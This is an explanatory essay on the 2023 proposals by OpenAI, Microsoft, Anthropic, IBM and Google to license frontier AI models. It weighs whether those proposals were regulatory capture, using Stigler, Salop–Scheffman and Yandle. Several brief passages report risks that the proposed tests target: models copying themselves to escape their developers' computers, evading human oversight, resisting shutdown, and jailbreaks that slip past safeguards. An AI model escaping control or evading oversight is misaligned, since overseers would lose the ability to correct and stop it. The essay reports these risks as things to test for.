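# AI Developers' 2023 Calls for Licensing and the Accusation That They Wanted a Moat

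## Licensing, the AI market of early 2023, and regulatory capture

In May 2023 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, told a US Senate subcommittee that the government should consider licensing the most capable AI models. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, published a similar plan later that month. Both proposals concerned frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest capability reached at the time. The companies that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier developers.

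Companies seldom ask for regulation of their own products. Senator Richard Durbin, who chaired the full committee, said at the hearing that he could not recall large corporations pleading with the Senate to regulate them, according to the transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). Open-source advocates, investors and several well-known researchers said the leading AI companies were asking for regulation because they wanted a moat, business slang for a lasting advantage that keeps competitors from taking a company's customers.

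The argument that followed often confused the effect licensing would have had on competition with the developers' reasons for asking for it. These are separate questions, because a rule may drive small companies out of business even if its backers cared only about safety, and a company may ask for a sensible rule out of greed.

### What a license is

A license, in this dispute, is government permission without which a company may not develop or release a model, and which the government can withdraw. (Software companies also use the word for the terms on which they let others use their code. Those terms are a private contract and have nothing to do with the matter.)

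Prescription drugs are a familiar case. Under the U.S. Code's *New drugs* section, nobody may put a new drug into interstate commerce until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved an application for it. The applicant must submit full reports of its safety and effectiveness studies, a list of components, a description of how it makes the drug, and the proposed label. The agency then has 180 days to approve the application or offer the company a hearing, unless both agree to a longer period. The agency's rules also allow it to withdraw an approval, according to FDA's *New Drug and Antibiotic Regulations Part 3*.

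Registration is much weaker than licensing because it only requires a company to tell the government about something. Drug factories that export to the United States must register with the FDA, but the FDA warns consumers that registration "does not denote approval". If the agency does nothing, a company that needs a license has to wait, while one that only has to register can go ahead.

A testing duty requires a company to examine its product and, usually, to report what it found. Drug licensing includes such a duty, since manufacturers run the trials and FDA staff evaluate the results, but a government could require tests and still let the company decide whether to release the product. In an audit, someone other than the product's makers checks whether a company is following the rules. FDA factory inspections are similar, and they cover even products that need no approval. For example,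 companies can sell many dietary supplements without notifying the agency, but it still inspects the facilities and monitors reports of harm.

Liability is a duty to pay for harm after it occurs, usually enforced by lawsuits, while licensing requires permission in advance. At the hearing, Senator Lindsey Graham said that the buyer of a ladder that doesn't work can sue its maker, but nobody can simply decide to build a nuclear power plant, because a commission licenses those. He wanted an agency that could grant and revoke AI companies' licenses, and Altman agreed.

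A regulator can combine these instruments and apply them to only part of an industry. The FDA generally requires approval for the riskiest medical devices, such as mechanical heart valves, but exempts the makers of most low-risk ones, such as tongue depressors, even from notifying it before sale. Infant formula falls in between, since the manufacturer must submit its formula at least 90 days before marketing it, and the agency may object but does not approve it. "Licensing AI" could therefore burden three companies or three thousand, depending on where the government sets the threshold, which it could base on, for example, a model's abilities or the amount of computation used to train it.

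Licensing matters for competition because it lets an official keep a willing and solvent competitor out of the market altogether, in addition to making it more expensive to do business, as testing, audits and liability do.

### The market in the spring of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by January 2023 it reported more than 100 million monthly users, according to *Old Moats for New Models*, an economic study of competition in the industry by Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj. GPT-4, a more capable model, followed in March. Altman told the senators that OpenAI had spent over six months testing it before release. Customers could use GPT-4 over the internet, through OpenAI or Microsoft, but could not download it. Anthropic kept its Claude models closed in the same way.

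Few companies could build anything comparable. Developers needed very large numbers of specialised chips, called GPUs, to train a model and run it for customers. Altman said at the hearing that OpenAI was so short of GPUs that it would love it if people used its product less. Azoulay and colleagues illustrate the scale with Meta's later plan to have 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2024, worth roughly $10 billion at retail prices. Developers also needed huge collections of text, and engineers with practical knowledge of training that textbooks don't teach.

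OpenAI got much of its money and computing power from Microsoft, which had announced a new multibillion-dollar investment in January 2023. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified beside Altman and himself favoured an FDA-style safety review, described OpenAI as "largely beholden to Microsoft". The two companies that called for licensing that May were not independent voices, because they profited from the same models.

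Unplanned competition also came from models that anyone could download. A trained model consists largely of its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, and anyone who has them can run and modify the model without paying to train it. Models whose weights are available for anyone to download are called open-weight models, though in 2023 most people called them "open source". On March 3, 2023, about a week after Meta began taking applications from researchers for access to its LLaMA model, the weights appeared as a download on the message board 4chan.

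Researchers at Stanford quickly adapted LLaMA into Alpaca, a model that followed instructions, and a group from several universities produced Vicuna. Within a month, developers had tuned versions on human feedback and compressed others to run on smaller machines. A Google employee concluded in a memo, which also soon leaked, that neither Google nor OpenAI had a moat. By Azoulay and colleagues' count, close to 30% of the language models that startups and academic groups had introduced by the end of the year were built on LLaMA or its direct descendants.

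It is harder to say how serious a threat this was to the leaders. Azoulay and colleagues caution against taking claims of parity with GPT-4 at face value, because the tests then in use were poor. They expected a few large firms to dominate anyway, partly because of safety work and mounting regulatory burdens. Companies that already had safety teams and testing procedures would find it cheaper to satisfy a regulator, and the regulator would be more likely to believe them. A company would have this advantage even if it had built up its safety staff with no thought of competitors.

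### Why a company might want to be regulated

By 2023, economists had been studying businesses that welcome regulation for half a century. The usual starting point is George Stigler's 1971 article *The theory of economic regulation*, which attacked the assumption that governments regulate mainly to protect the public. Stigler wrote that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry" and works primarily for its benefit. People now use the term regulatory capture for regulation that comes to serve the regulated industry, or its largest firms, instead of the public. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase in the article.

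Stigler's reasoning starts from the state's power to coerce, which no company has. An industry with political influence could ask for cash, but a subsidy attracts newcomers who take a share of it, so the industry does better to ask the state to keep them out. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry into the US airline business and had not allowed a single new trunk line since its creation in 1938. He observed that licenses work especially well for keeping newcomers out of the professions because practising without one is a crime.

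In Stigler's account, voters tolerate regulation that favors an industry because each of them loses too little to make learning about it worthwhile. The industry gains a great deal and can offer a political party votes and money in return.

The biggest firms don't always win. Stigler thought that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. He cited the US government's rationing of oil imports in 1959, which gave the smallest refiners quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input and the largest only 3.8%. On this view, control of entry favours existing companies over future ones, so in 2023 it would have protected some established startups too.

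The theory has well-known weaknesses. ProMarket's retrospective on the article's fiftieth anniversary objected to the words "as a rule", since some regulation plainly hurts the businesses under it. It also noted that the theory does not easily explain why the United States later abolished so many of the entry controls Stigler described. Stigler admitted that his statistics on occupational licensing were weak, with more than half of the coefficients not significant.

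A milder version has lasted better. The economist Sam Peltzman, as summarised in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), accepts that a rule can do good on balance and still weaken competition. One of his examples is drug approval, whose costs established firms can bear much more easily than small innovators can. Another is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which was meant to make banks safer and led many small banks to leave the business.

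*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) gave the mechanism behind such cases its standard name. Salop and Scheffman compared two ways a large firm can hurt a competitor. It can cut its prices below cost, but it then loses money on every sale, and it makes more sales than its victim. Or it can raise the competitor's costs. This is profitable at once, even if the competitor survives, because a firm with higher costs produces less, which lets the large firm charge more or sell more. Their examples included government rules. They wrote that a compulsory product standard may shut out rivals and cost the dominant firm almost nothing.

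They also worked out when the strategy is profitable. Picture one dominant firm and a fringe of small ones that follow its price. If the dominant firm keeps its output the same, it gains when

rise in market price > rise in its own average cost.

How far the price rises depends on how much the rule adds to the small firms' marginal cost (the cost of producing one more unit) and on how customers react. If customers would leave at the slightest increase, the price cannot rise, and the dominant firm has only added to its own costs.

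To see why this condition matters, suppose a license costs every company, whatever its size, $10 million a year in tests, paperwork and staff. That is 1% of revenue for a firm that takes in $1 billion and 50% for a firm that takes in $20 million. If both used to keep a fifth of their revenue as profit, the large firm's profit falls from $200 million to $190 million, while the small firm goes from a $4 million profit to a $6 million loss and presumably closes.

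But the large firm is also $10 million worse off. Taking over all of the small firm's customers at the same margin would bring in only $4 million. To come out ahead, the large firm would have to take over the customers of three such rivals, or raise its prices by a little over 1% without losing sales. An uneven burden therefore isn't enough to show that the large firm has a motive to support the rule. One also has to know how many competitors the rule would remove and how much their business was worth.

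The example also departs from the original model because a license fee of this kind is a fixed cost. Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* that the traditional theory dealt with variable costs, which grow with output. A fixed cost does not raise the cost of producing the next unit, but it can drive small firms out or deter them from starting, a possibility that Salop and Scheffman also mention.

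### Bootleggers, Baptists and the question of motive

Bruce Yandle's 1983 essay *Bootleggers and Baptists* added the idea that bears most directly on the moat accusation. In the 1970s Yandle reviewed proposed regulations for the US government. He expected companies to welcome his efforts to strike out the expensive ones, but some were afraid he would succeed. He explained this with the laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for such laws because they disapprove of drinking, and bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, support them because the legal sellers have to close. Yandle thought the most successful schemes of this sort were those that answered a real public concern. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, published in 1999, he called the theory "perhaps novel but crude".

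Economic theory shows that a company in OpenAI's position could have had a selfish reason to want a license, but it cannot show that the company acted on that reason, because a sincere company would have asked for the same thing. Evidence favours one explanation over another only if it is more likely under the first than under the second, and on Yandle's account bootleggers and Baptists are both likely to support the law. One person may even be both, frightened of the technology and aware that licensing would be good for business.

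Stigler's own work includes such a case, in which both private interest and public concern shaped the same rules. In the early 1930s every US state limited the weight of trucks, which were taking freight from the railroads. Stigler found that the limits on four-wheel trucks were stricter in states where railroad hauls were short and trucks competed with railroads most. The limits were also stricter where the roads were poor, which he attributed to public concern about damage to the highways.

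Sometimes, though, the terms of a rule are better evidence of who influenced it. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the railroad. A heavy truck does the same damage to a road however many stations it serves. Stigler thought the railroads' influence on the rule was incontrovertible.

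## What OpenAI and other developers proposed in 2023

Between May 16 and June 22, 2023, OpenAI set out its ideas on licensing five times: in Altman's prepared testimony, his answers at the hearing, a post on its website, a filing with the Commerce Department, and written replies to senators. No two versions are quite the same, and they differ on whether a company would need permission or might only have to register, whether the United States needed a new agency, and which models the rules would cover. By June the company wanted licenses only for "future generations" of models, which left out GPT-4, the most capable model it sold.

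Other developers disagreed with OpenAI and with each other. Microsoft wanted licensing for data centers as well as models. Anthropic asked for mandatory safety tests without using the word "license". IBM and Google preferred to rely mainly on existing regulators.

### What Altman told the Senate

In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, his prepared statement for May 16, Altman (2023) wrote that companies working on the most powerful models should have to meet a set of safety requirements. The company's own staff and outsiders would test a model before release, and the company would publish the results. To ensure this, he suggested that the government consider "a combination of licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above "a crucial threshold of capabilities". He also mentioned incentives for full compliance, without describing them.

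Altman's written statement suggested licensing or registration, so Congress could have followed it by setting up a register of powerful models, with no official able to stop any of them. In his spoken opening, he asked for "licensing and testing requirements" and left out registration. He may have been condensing the text. But the senators questioned him about what he had said aloud, and none of them asked whether a register would be enough.

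In his prepared statement, Altman wanted experts and organizations of many kinds to write safety standards and update them regularly, and he wanted governments to look into international oversight. He did not request a new American agency in the statement. The idea came up in questioning, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript. Marcus told Senator Durbin that the country probably needed a Cabinet-level organization for AI. Altman then told Senator Graham that OpenAI would be enthusiastic about the agency Graham wanted.

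Senator John Kennedy drew out the most detailed version. He asked the witnesses to assume that many members of Congress do not understand AI, that this might not stop them from regulating it in a harmful way, and that a "berserk wing" of the AI community could use the technology to kill everyone. What two or three reforms would each of them make as king or queen for a day? Altman said he would:

1. form an agency that licenses any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities", can take the license away, and makes sure that companies meet safety standards;
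2. build those standards around tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape from its developer's computers, and require a model to pass specific tests before release;
3. require audits by independent experts, who would say whether a model met the stated thresholds.

This scheme was much stronger than the one in his prepared statement, since a model could fail safety tests and a company could lose its license. Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer such rules. Altman replied that he loved his current job and offered to recommend people who would be. The offer may have been ordinary politeness, but it also fits George Stigler's argument that industries tend to shape their own regulation for their benefit.

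The license would have covered developing a model as well as releasing it. When Senator Josh Hawley asked about a public letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, Altman answered that what mattered was audits, adversarial testing and standards that a model must pass "before training". A model can't literally pass a test before training, because there is nothing to test until training has begun. Before then, a regulator could examine only the company's plans, its security and a forecast of what the model would be able to do.

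### Which models he had in mind

Senator Mazie Hirono said she couldn't picture a licensing scheme for a tool with so many uses. When Altman suggested labels for AI-generated images, she pointed out that those didn't require licensing, and he agreed. He wanted licensing for the approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, and "not for what these models are capable of today". He added that reaching AGI might take a long time.

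Senator Jon Ossoff asked Altman what a law should cover. Altman first said he would leave alone smaller companies, open-source models and researchers working at a smaller scale. Some rules might still apply to them, but only systems above a threshold would "need to be licensed in a very intense way". He offered two ways to set that threshold.

Altman thought the easiest way to set the threshold was by the amount of compute used in training, which a company can estimate before it starts and an inspector can check. He warned that the threshold would have to change and could go up or down. He said it would go down as developers discovered more efficient algorithms.

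Some figures from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, show how awkward this would be. The number of chips used to train a model was growing two to five times a year, Amodei (2023) told the Senate in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, while the chips doubled in speed every one to two years and algorithms became about twice as efficient every year. Suppose that a law had drawn the line in 2023 at *T*, the compute in the largest training run of the day. After three years of better algorithms, a developer could build an equally capable model with

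*T* ÷ 2³ = *T*/8,

and the law would miss it. Lowering the line to *T*/8 would solve that problem. But more and faster chips would meanwhile have multiplied the compute in the largest runs by roughly 2.8 to 10 times a year, or by between 22 and 1,000 times over the three years. The lower line would then catch the leading models and also models that used less than a hundredth as much compute.

Whether the licensing threshold should rise or fall therefore depends on what the license is for. A regulator who wants to control a particular danger has to keep lowering the threshold, and will eventually have to license small companies. Licensing only the few leading developers requires raising it, which lets the earlier danger spread. Altman told Ossoff that he wanted to spare startups and the open-source community, but the reason he gave for moving the threshold was a reason to lower it.

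Altman preferred a capability threshold, which he considered harder to set but more accurate. When Ossoff asked which capabilities should count, Altman said he would rather send a thoughtful answer later. Ossoff pressed him to improvise, and he named two: the ability to persuade people or influence their behavior and beliefs, and the ability to help create new biological agents.

A persuasion threshold fits badly with what Altman had told Hirono. Earlier in the hearing, he had told Hawley that the ability of "these models" to manipulate and persuade was one of his greatest concerns, with an election due the following year. Marcus had mentioned a study suggesting that opinionated language models change their users' views. If influencing beliefs were enough to require a license, GPT-4 would probably have needed one, and so might much weaker models that anyone could download. Altman gave the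 answer off the cuff after asking not to, and OpenAI did not list persuasion among its licensing criteria in its later documents that spring. Still, his answer shows how many models a capability threshold could cover if lawmakers chose the wrong capability.

Senator Peter Welch asked Altman about the dangers of creating an agency. Altman said it might slow American industry while China or another country moved ahead, and might impose a burden that a company like OpenAI could handle but a smaller one could not. "The regulatory pressure should be on us," he said, and on Google and the few others in the lead. He did not want to exempt small developers from everything, telling Welch that someone can still cause great harm with a smaller model.

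Welch then returned to Graham's comparison with nuclear reactors, and Altman called it a great analogy. The analogy fits his plan poorly, because the United States licenses small research reactors as well as power plants.

### How OpenAI narrowed the proposal

Six days after the hearing, Altman and two of his co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They defined superintelligence as future systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI". They thought that within ten years AI could conceivably exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations.

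The founders wanted an international authority for such efforts, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. The authority would oversee any project above a certain threshold of capability or compute, and could inspect systems, demand audits, test for compliance with safety standards, and restrict how widely a developer deployed a system. Companies could begin by adopting parts of the scheme voluntarily, and individual countries could then put it into law. The founders wanted the authority to focus on threats to humanity's existence and let each country decide questions such as what an AI may say.

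They also suggested that the leading developers might agree to limit how fast AI capabilities grow each year, backed by the new organization's power. Competitors who made such an agreement on their own would risk breaking antitrust law.

OpenAI's "Governance of superintelligence" said that companies and open-source projects should be free to develop models below "a significant capability threshold" without "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits". The plan did not cover existing systems such as GPT-4, because OpenAI thought their risks were similar to those of other internet technologies and society's likely ways of dealing with them seemed appropriate.

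The founders' remarks about today's systems were general and agree with what Altman had told Hirono, though the post and the testimony could have concerned different licenses. OpenAI might have wanted a national license for models somewhat stronger than GPT-4 and an international one for superintelligence. The two are compatible, and the founders did not say that the post replaced anything.

OpenAI returned to national licensing on June 12. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, had asked in April for comments on how to hold AI developers accountable. In OpenAI's *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023), the company supported both registration and licensing for "future generations of the most highly capable foundation models". (A foundation model is one that a developer trains on a large amount of data and that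 people can then use for many different tasks.)

OpenAI now distinguished registration from licensing. Companies would disclose training runs they expected to produce highly capable models, so that policymakers could follow frontier development. They might also need a license to create models "likely to prove more capable than models previously shown to be safe". A licensee would have to assess a model's risks before release and adopt the best available security and safeguards. OpenAI compared this to the licenses common in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. It added that the government could also license computing providers to make the rules easier to enforce.

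The company had not previously offered a threshold of this kind, and it works differently from a fixed line. If *C* is the expected capability of a new model and *S* is the highest capability that anyone has shown to be safe, a developer needs a license when

*C* > *S*.

If regulators accepted that GPT-4 was safe, a startup could match GPT-4 without a license, while OpenAI would need one for its next model. Each time a licensee showed that a stronger model was safe, the threshold *S* would rise, and companies with weaker models could build stronger ones without a license. On this reading, the burden falls on whoever is ahead, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to stop others from catching up.

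OpenAI's wording could also be read in a way that would have let a regulator require a license for an open-weight model but not for an equally capable GPT-4. The company did not explain who would decide that a model had been shown to be safe, or whether that finding would apply to other models of the same ability. Altman had told the Senate that OpenAI offered its most capable models through its own services, which let it watch for misuse and act on it. If GPT-4 was safe partly for that reason, its record is little evidence that an equally capable open-weight model would be safe, because the developer of an open-weight model cannot watch what people do with it.

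Ten days later Altman replied in writing to the senators' follow-up questions. In his *Questions for the Record* (2023), he gave Kennedy and Durbin the same answer on regulation, taken largely from the NTIA comment. He again limited licensing to future generations of models. He said it was still unresolved how to define those models precisely and how to avoid unnecessary burdens on smaller firms. He no longer included the license for computing providers, and he did not mention a new agency, which had been the first item on the list he gave Kennedy in May.

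Kennedy had also asked which specific tests a model must pass before release. Altman sent the GPT-4 System Card, which described the risks OpenAI had looked for in the model, and explained how the company made release decisions. An internal safety board reviewed models that were likely to be much more capable than earlier ones. Sometimes OpenAI set a numerical target, such as the percentage of harmful outputs a model should refuse. At other times, staff judged whether their understanding of the risks had "converged" to a stable point.

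No existing test was ready for an agency to adopt. Altman acknowledged this when he described standardized tests as an area of active research at several companies. So a licensing authority that opened in 2023 would have had to rely heavily on the developers' own judgment or invent the tests itself.

Altman was cautious about liability, which Hawley had proposed as an alternative to an agency. He wanted AI services, the companies that build products on them, and users each to bear responsibility for the choices they control. He wrote that overly strict rules could lead companies to restrict useful and lawful uses, while lax ones would let a company profit at society's expense. He thought a court should consider, for instance, whether a developer had built reasonable safeguards and whether the user had deliberately got around them.

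The June documents were at most a partial retreat from Altman's testimony. He had said on May 16 that existing models did not need licenses, and the later texts put this in writing. OpenAI stopped repeating its demand for a new American agency with a set of pass-or-fail tests, but did not withdraw it in these documents.

### Microsoft's blueprint

Microsoft published its plan, *Governing AI* (2023), on May 25, nine days after the hearing. The company endorsed Altman's call for a license and supported a new regulator to run the system, in far more detail than OpenAI did.

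Microsoft's plan divided the industry into layers. The top layer is applications, such as a chatbot or a program that a bank uses to decide on mortgages. Microsoft thought existing law was mostly sufficient for these, because a bank that discriminates by race breaks the law whether or not it uses AI, though agencies such as the FDA would need more experts. It thought new law was necessary for the powerful models underneath the applications and for the data centers that run them.

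To get a model license, a developer might have to notify the regulator before a large training run, look systematically for dangerous or unexpected capabilities, and let internal and external experts test the model, with several checkpoints along the way. The license would permit particular uses. The regulator would control the model's release based on its assessed risk, and monitoring would continue after release.

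The data center would need its own license. Its operator would have to meet requirements for cybersecurity, physical security and safety engineering, and possibly comply with export controls. Microsoft also proposed a version of the "Know Your Customer" rules that require banks to verify who their clients are and look for suspicious transactions. Developers would have to know which cloud they were using, and for sensitive uses the cloud operator would have to know who was using the model. The operator might also report any customer who appeared to be doing a large training run, so that the regulator could investigate. These rules would make it hard for a company to find a data center where it could train a powerful model without permission.

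Microsoft proposed separate rules for AI that controls electricity grids, water systems, traffic and other critical infrastructure. Operators would have to install "safety brakes," which let people shut a system down, and could run such systems only in licensed data centers. These rules would depend on how an operator used the AI, so they might apply to a utility that had never trained a frontier model.

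Microsoft proposed licensing a business it was already in. It had built OpenAI a supercomputer in Iowa with more than 285,000 processor cores and 10,000 advanced GPUs. The company wrote that a developer or a utility could qualify with its own facilities, without being a giant cloud provider, and that developers would still have several vendors to choose from. The number of vendors would have depended on how strict and expensive the requirements became, and Microsoft left those open. It promised to help governments choose the threshold, write the requirements and enforce them. Governments would have needed the help. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, had warned that the companies would "run circles around" an agency without money and scientific expertise. But help from the companies it licensed would also have made an agency dependent on them.

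Like Altman, Microsoft preferred a capability threshold in the long run. It called compute an imperfect measure that would probably not last, since developers keep finding ways to get more capability from less compute. Because nobody had yet worked out which capabilities should count, Microsoft suggested starting with a compute threshold and replacing it "in short order".

The most natural reading of the two plans is that GPT-4 would have needed a license under Microsoft's but not under OpenAI's, although both companies were selling the model. Microsoft wrote that it wanted to regulate only a small number of very advanced models, not "the rich ecosystem of AI models that exists today". Yet it used GPT-4 to illustrate the class of highly capable models, and it referred to "today's highly capable AI models" when it explained why data centers needed licenses. It also reported that the Alignment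 Research Center, a nonprofit, had tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude and found them unable to evade human oversight or make themselves hard to shut down, but it did not offer this as a reason to exempt them.

The plan would also have restricted open-weight models more than closed ones. Microsoft wanted highly capable models to run only in licensed data centers, and a developer that publishes its weights cannot control where people run them. Microsoft noted that many experts considered secrecy about weights essential for security. Developers could still have published the weights of models below the threshold, but they would have had no obvious way to publish the weights of models above it and keep a license.

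### Anthropic, IBM and the rest

By the time Amodei testified on July 25, Blumenthal was proposing a licensing regime for companies engaged in high-risk AI development. In his prepared testimony, Amodei recommended a "testing and auditing regime" in which new models would have to pass "a rigorous battery of safety tests" during development and again before release. He did not ask for a licensing regime in that testimony.

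Amodei thought the most urgent tests concerned national security, particularly biology. Anthropic had spent six months working with biosecurity experts to study whether AI could help someone use biology to cause harm. He reported that models at the time could supply some of the difficult steps, though incompletely and unreliably, and that models two or three years later might supply them all. Tests could also cover bias, privacy, and a model's ability to escape human control. He thought standards this strict might substantially slow AI development, and that this might be necessary.

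A test that a model must pass may amount to a license, depending on who decides whether the model has passed. Amodei compared AI models to cars and airplanes, which the United States regulates quite differently. Carmakers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal standards, and the government can order a recall if they do not. An aircraft manufacturer needs the Federal Aviation Administration to approve its design. Anthropic was asking for a testing duty if AI was to be regulated like cars, but for a license under another name if it was to be regulated like aircraft. In his spoken statement, which Hendrix (2023) published in *Transcript*, Amodei said that the tests should include some by third parties and by national security experts in government, which is closer to how aircraft are regulated.

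He suggested the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, as the overseer. NIST sets standards but does not regulate industries, so Congress would have had to give it new powers before it could block a release.

Anthropic's plan was also broader than OpenAI's in one respect. Amodei wrote that legislation could make the tests compulsory "for all models" and require developers to meet certain standards before deployment. Read literally, that includes the startups and open-source projects that Altman wanted to spare. Amodei may have meant all new and powerful models, a description he used elsewhere, but he did not propose a threshold. He also worried that people with bad intentions could repurpose open-weight models if those models became powerful enough. He listed "uncontrolled release" beside theft as a way the country could lose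 control of trained models.

IBM instead wanted the government to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Christina Montgomery, its chief privacy and trust officer, called this "precision regulation" when she testified beside Altman in May. A company that used AI for a high-risk purpose would have to assess its effects on the public, test it for bias and disclose how it performed. Montgomery praised the European Union's AI Act, then a draft, which sorted AI products by level of risk.

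Graham asked Montgomery whether the country needed an agency for AI. "I don't think so," she said. He asked whether companies should need a license to produce AI tools, and she replied, "some of them, potentially, yes." Montgomery told Senator Chris Coons that she did not want to slow action on present risks, and that existing regulators had said they could act in their own fields. Coons answered that those regulators lacked money and legal powers, and she agreed. When Senator Cory Booker asked whether she could imagine the need for a nimble agency to monitor AI, she said, "Oh, absolutely. Yes."

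IBM's opposition to an agency was therefore softer than her reply to Graham suggests, at least by the end of the morning. Its disagreement with OpenAI over what to regulate was more serious. Hirono raised the main difficulty when she observed that a person can ask the same AI tool for a joke or for material that amounts to election fraud. Rules about uses work well for a bank or an employer, which regulators can identify and require to file an assessment. They do little to stop someone who wants to make a pathogen and won't comply. A license for frontier models has the opposite weakness, since an employer can discriminate with a program too small and simple to need a license.

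Google, which owned Google DeepMind, took a position closer to IBM's. Its May white paper, which Microsoft quoted with approval, recommended that governments direct "sectoral regulators" to update their existing rules to cover AI. For example, a health regulator would deal with AI in medicine and a financial regulator with AI in banking. In its June comment to the NTIA, Google described this as a hub-and-spoke arrangement, with a body such as NIST advising each industry's regulators, and said it preferred this to a "Department of AI". Microsoft agreed with Google about how to regulate applications but disagreed about the underlying models.

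Google recommended a system without a new licensing agency, although it was one of the few companies able to compete with OpenAI at the frontier and could presumably have afforded a license as easily as Microsoft could. Its position doesn't fit the simple explanation that the large companies wanted a license because they were large.

On July 21 the White House announced voluntary commitments by seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection (a startup that made a chatbot called Pi), Meta (which had developed LLaMA), Microsoft and OpenAI. This was the one step that all the leading developers accepted. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models before release. Blumenthal welcomed the commitments four days later but called them "unspecific and unenforceable". Signing them is weak evidence of a company's view on licensing, because the seven included supporters of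 a license and companies that preferred existing regulators.

The table shows what each company asked for between May and July 2023.

| Company | License | New agency | Testing duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, for future models above a threshold | Yes at the May hearing; not repeated in its June filings | Yes, before release |
| Microsoft | Yes, for highly capable models and the data centers that run them | Yes | Yes, as a condition of the license |
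| Anthropic | Not by name, but models would have to pass tests before release | No; suggested NIST | Yes, during development and before release |
| IBM | "Some of them, potentially" | At first no, later open to one | Yes, for high-risk uses |
| Google | No general AI license in its plan; existing regulators for each industry | No | Voluntary commitment |
| Inflection and Meta | Not part of the July commitments | Not part of the July commitments | Voluntary commitment |

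## The case that licensing was a safety measure

Most products can be sold in the United States without prior approval, and the threat of lawsuits gives their makers a reason to be careful. Supporters of licensing thought this would not be enough for the most capable AI models, because some harms would be too large to pay for, nobody could recall a model once others had copied it, and one careless developer could endanger everyone.

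Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all worked at OpenAI, warned in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that developers may give too little weight to catastrophes, partly because a company cannot lose more than it owns. If a developer worth $30 billion releases a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, the expected damage is $1 billion, but the company's own expected loss is at most $30 million. It would refuse to spend $100 million on a safeguard that removed the danger, although the public would gain ten times as much. Insurance might not close the gap, because the damage could exceed what any insurer could cover and money cannot compensate people who die.

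Recalls have limits too. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid form of a common strep-throat drug that contained a poison used as antifreeze. The company had tested only its flavor, appearance and smell. The FDA sent out nearly all of its inspectors and chemists to find the drug, but more than 100 people died, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving frontier models before release. The next year Congress required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. The inspectors could look for crates of the drug, but Meta had no way to collect the copies of LLaMA's weights after they leaked.

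### The argument of "Frontier AI Regulation"

In July 2023, two months after Altman's testimony, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) developed these concerns into a detailed proposal. Four of the 24 authors were at OpenAI: Jade Leung, Cullen O'Keefe, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, who also held a post at the University of Toronto. Joslyn Barnhart and Lewis Ho were at Google DeepMind. Yonadav Shavit of Harvard worked on the paper as a contractor for OpenAI, Eric Horvitz was at Microsoft, and Sara Hooker was at Cohere For AI, the research arm of a company that sells language models.

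Three of the six lead authors worked for frontier developers. Most of the others came from universities and research institutes. The authors stated that their employers had not necessarily endorsed the paper, and Google in fact preferred to rely on existing regulators.

The authors were concerned about models whose abilities could threaten public safety. Their examples included helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, carrying out catastrophic cyberattacks, and evading human control. They did not think any existing model had reached that point, but they wanted regulators to assume that the next generation might. Their case rests on three problems.

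1. **Dangerous abilities can appear without warning.** A model's overall performance improves fairly smoothly with more computing power and data, but particular skills sometimes arrive suddenly. (Other researchers dispute how sudden these jumps are.) Users also discover abilities after release. For example, they found that simply telling a model to reason step by step could improve its answers.
2. **Safeguards fail.** Users keep finding ways to trick models into ignoring their developers' restrictions, and a developer cannot guard against an ability it doesn't know about.
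3. **Models spread.** Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, while running one cost far less, so many more people could misuse a model than could build it. They might get it from an open release, by theft or by imitation. Researchers took about two years to reproduce AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures. The team behind Alpaca spent less than $600 trying to recreate ChatGPT, though later research suggests that this method does not match the larger model.

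If all this is right, IBM's preferred rules on particular uses of AI are not enough, because a criminal or a hostile government with a copy of a model would ignore them.

Anderljung and colleagues then compared ways to make developers follow safety standards. They supported voluntary standards as a first step, partly because the companies had much of the expertise, but thought these would probably not be enough. They gave little argument for this. Competition between developers, which Askell and colleagues had analyzed four years earlier, is a better reason to think so.

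A stronger option was a supervisory authority that could demand information, publish the names of offenders, fine them and bar them from the market. The authors objected that such an authority punishes a breach only after it has happened. A fine does not bring back a dangerous model that thousands of people have downloaded. But they overstated the contrast with licensing, since an authority with inspectors and the power to block a release could also act in time. The main difference arises when the regulator is slow or unsure, because a model that needs a license can't be released until the regulator approves it.

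### Permission to release and permission to train

A deployment license, like drug approval, would let a developer release a model widely once it had shown that the model met the safety standards. A development license would apply earlier, before or during training. To get one, a developer might have to protect its models from theft, keep a register of safety incidents, and assess the risks of a training run before starting it.

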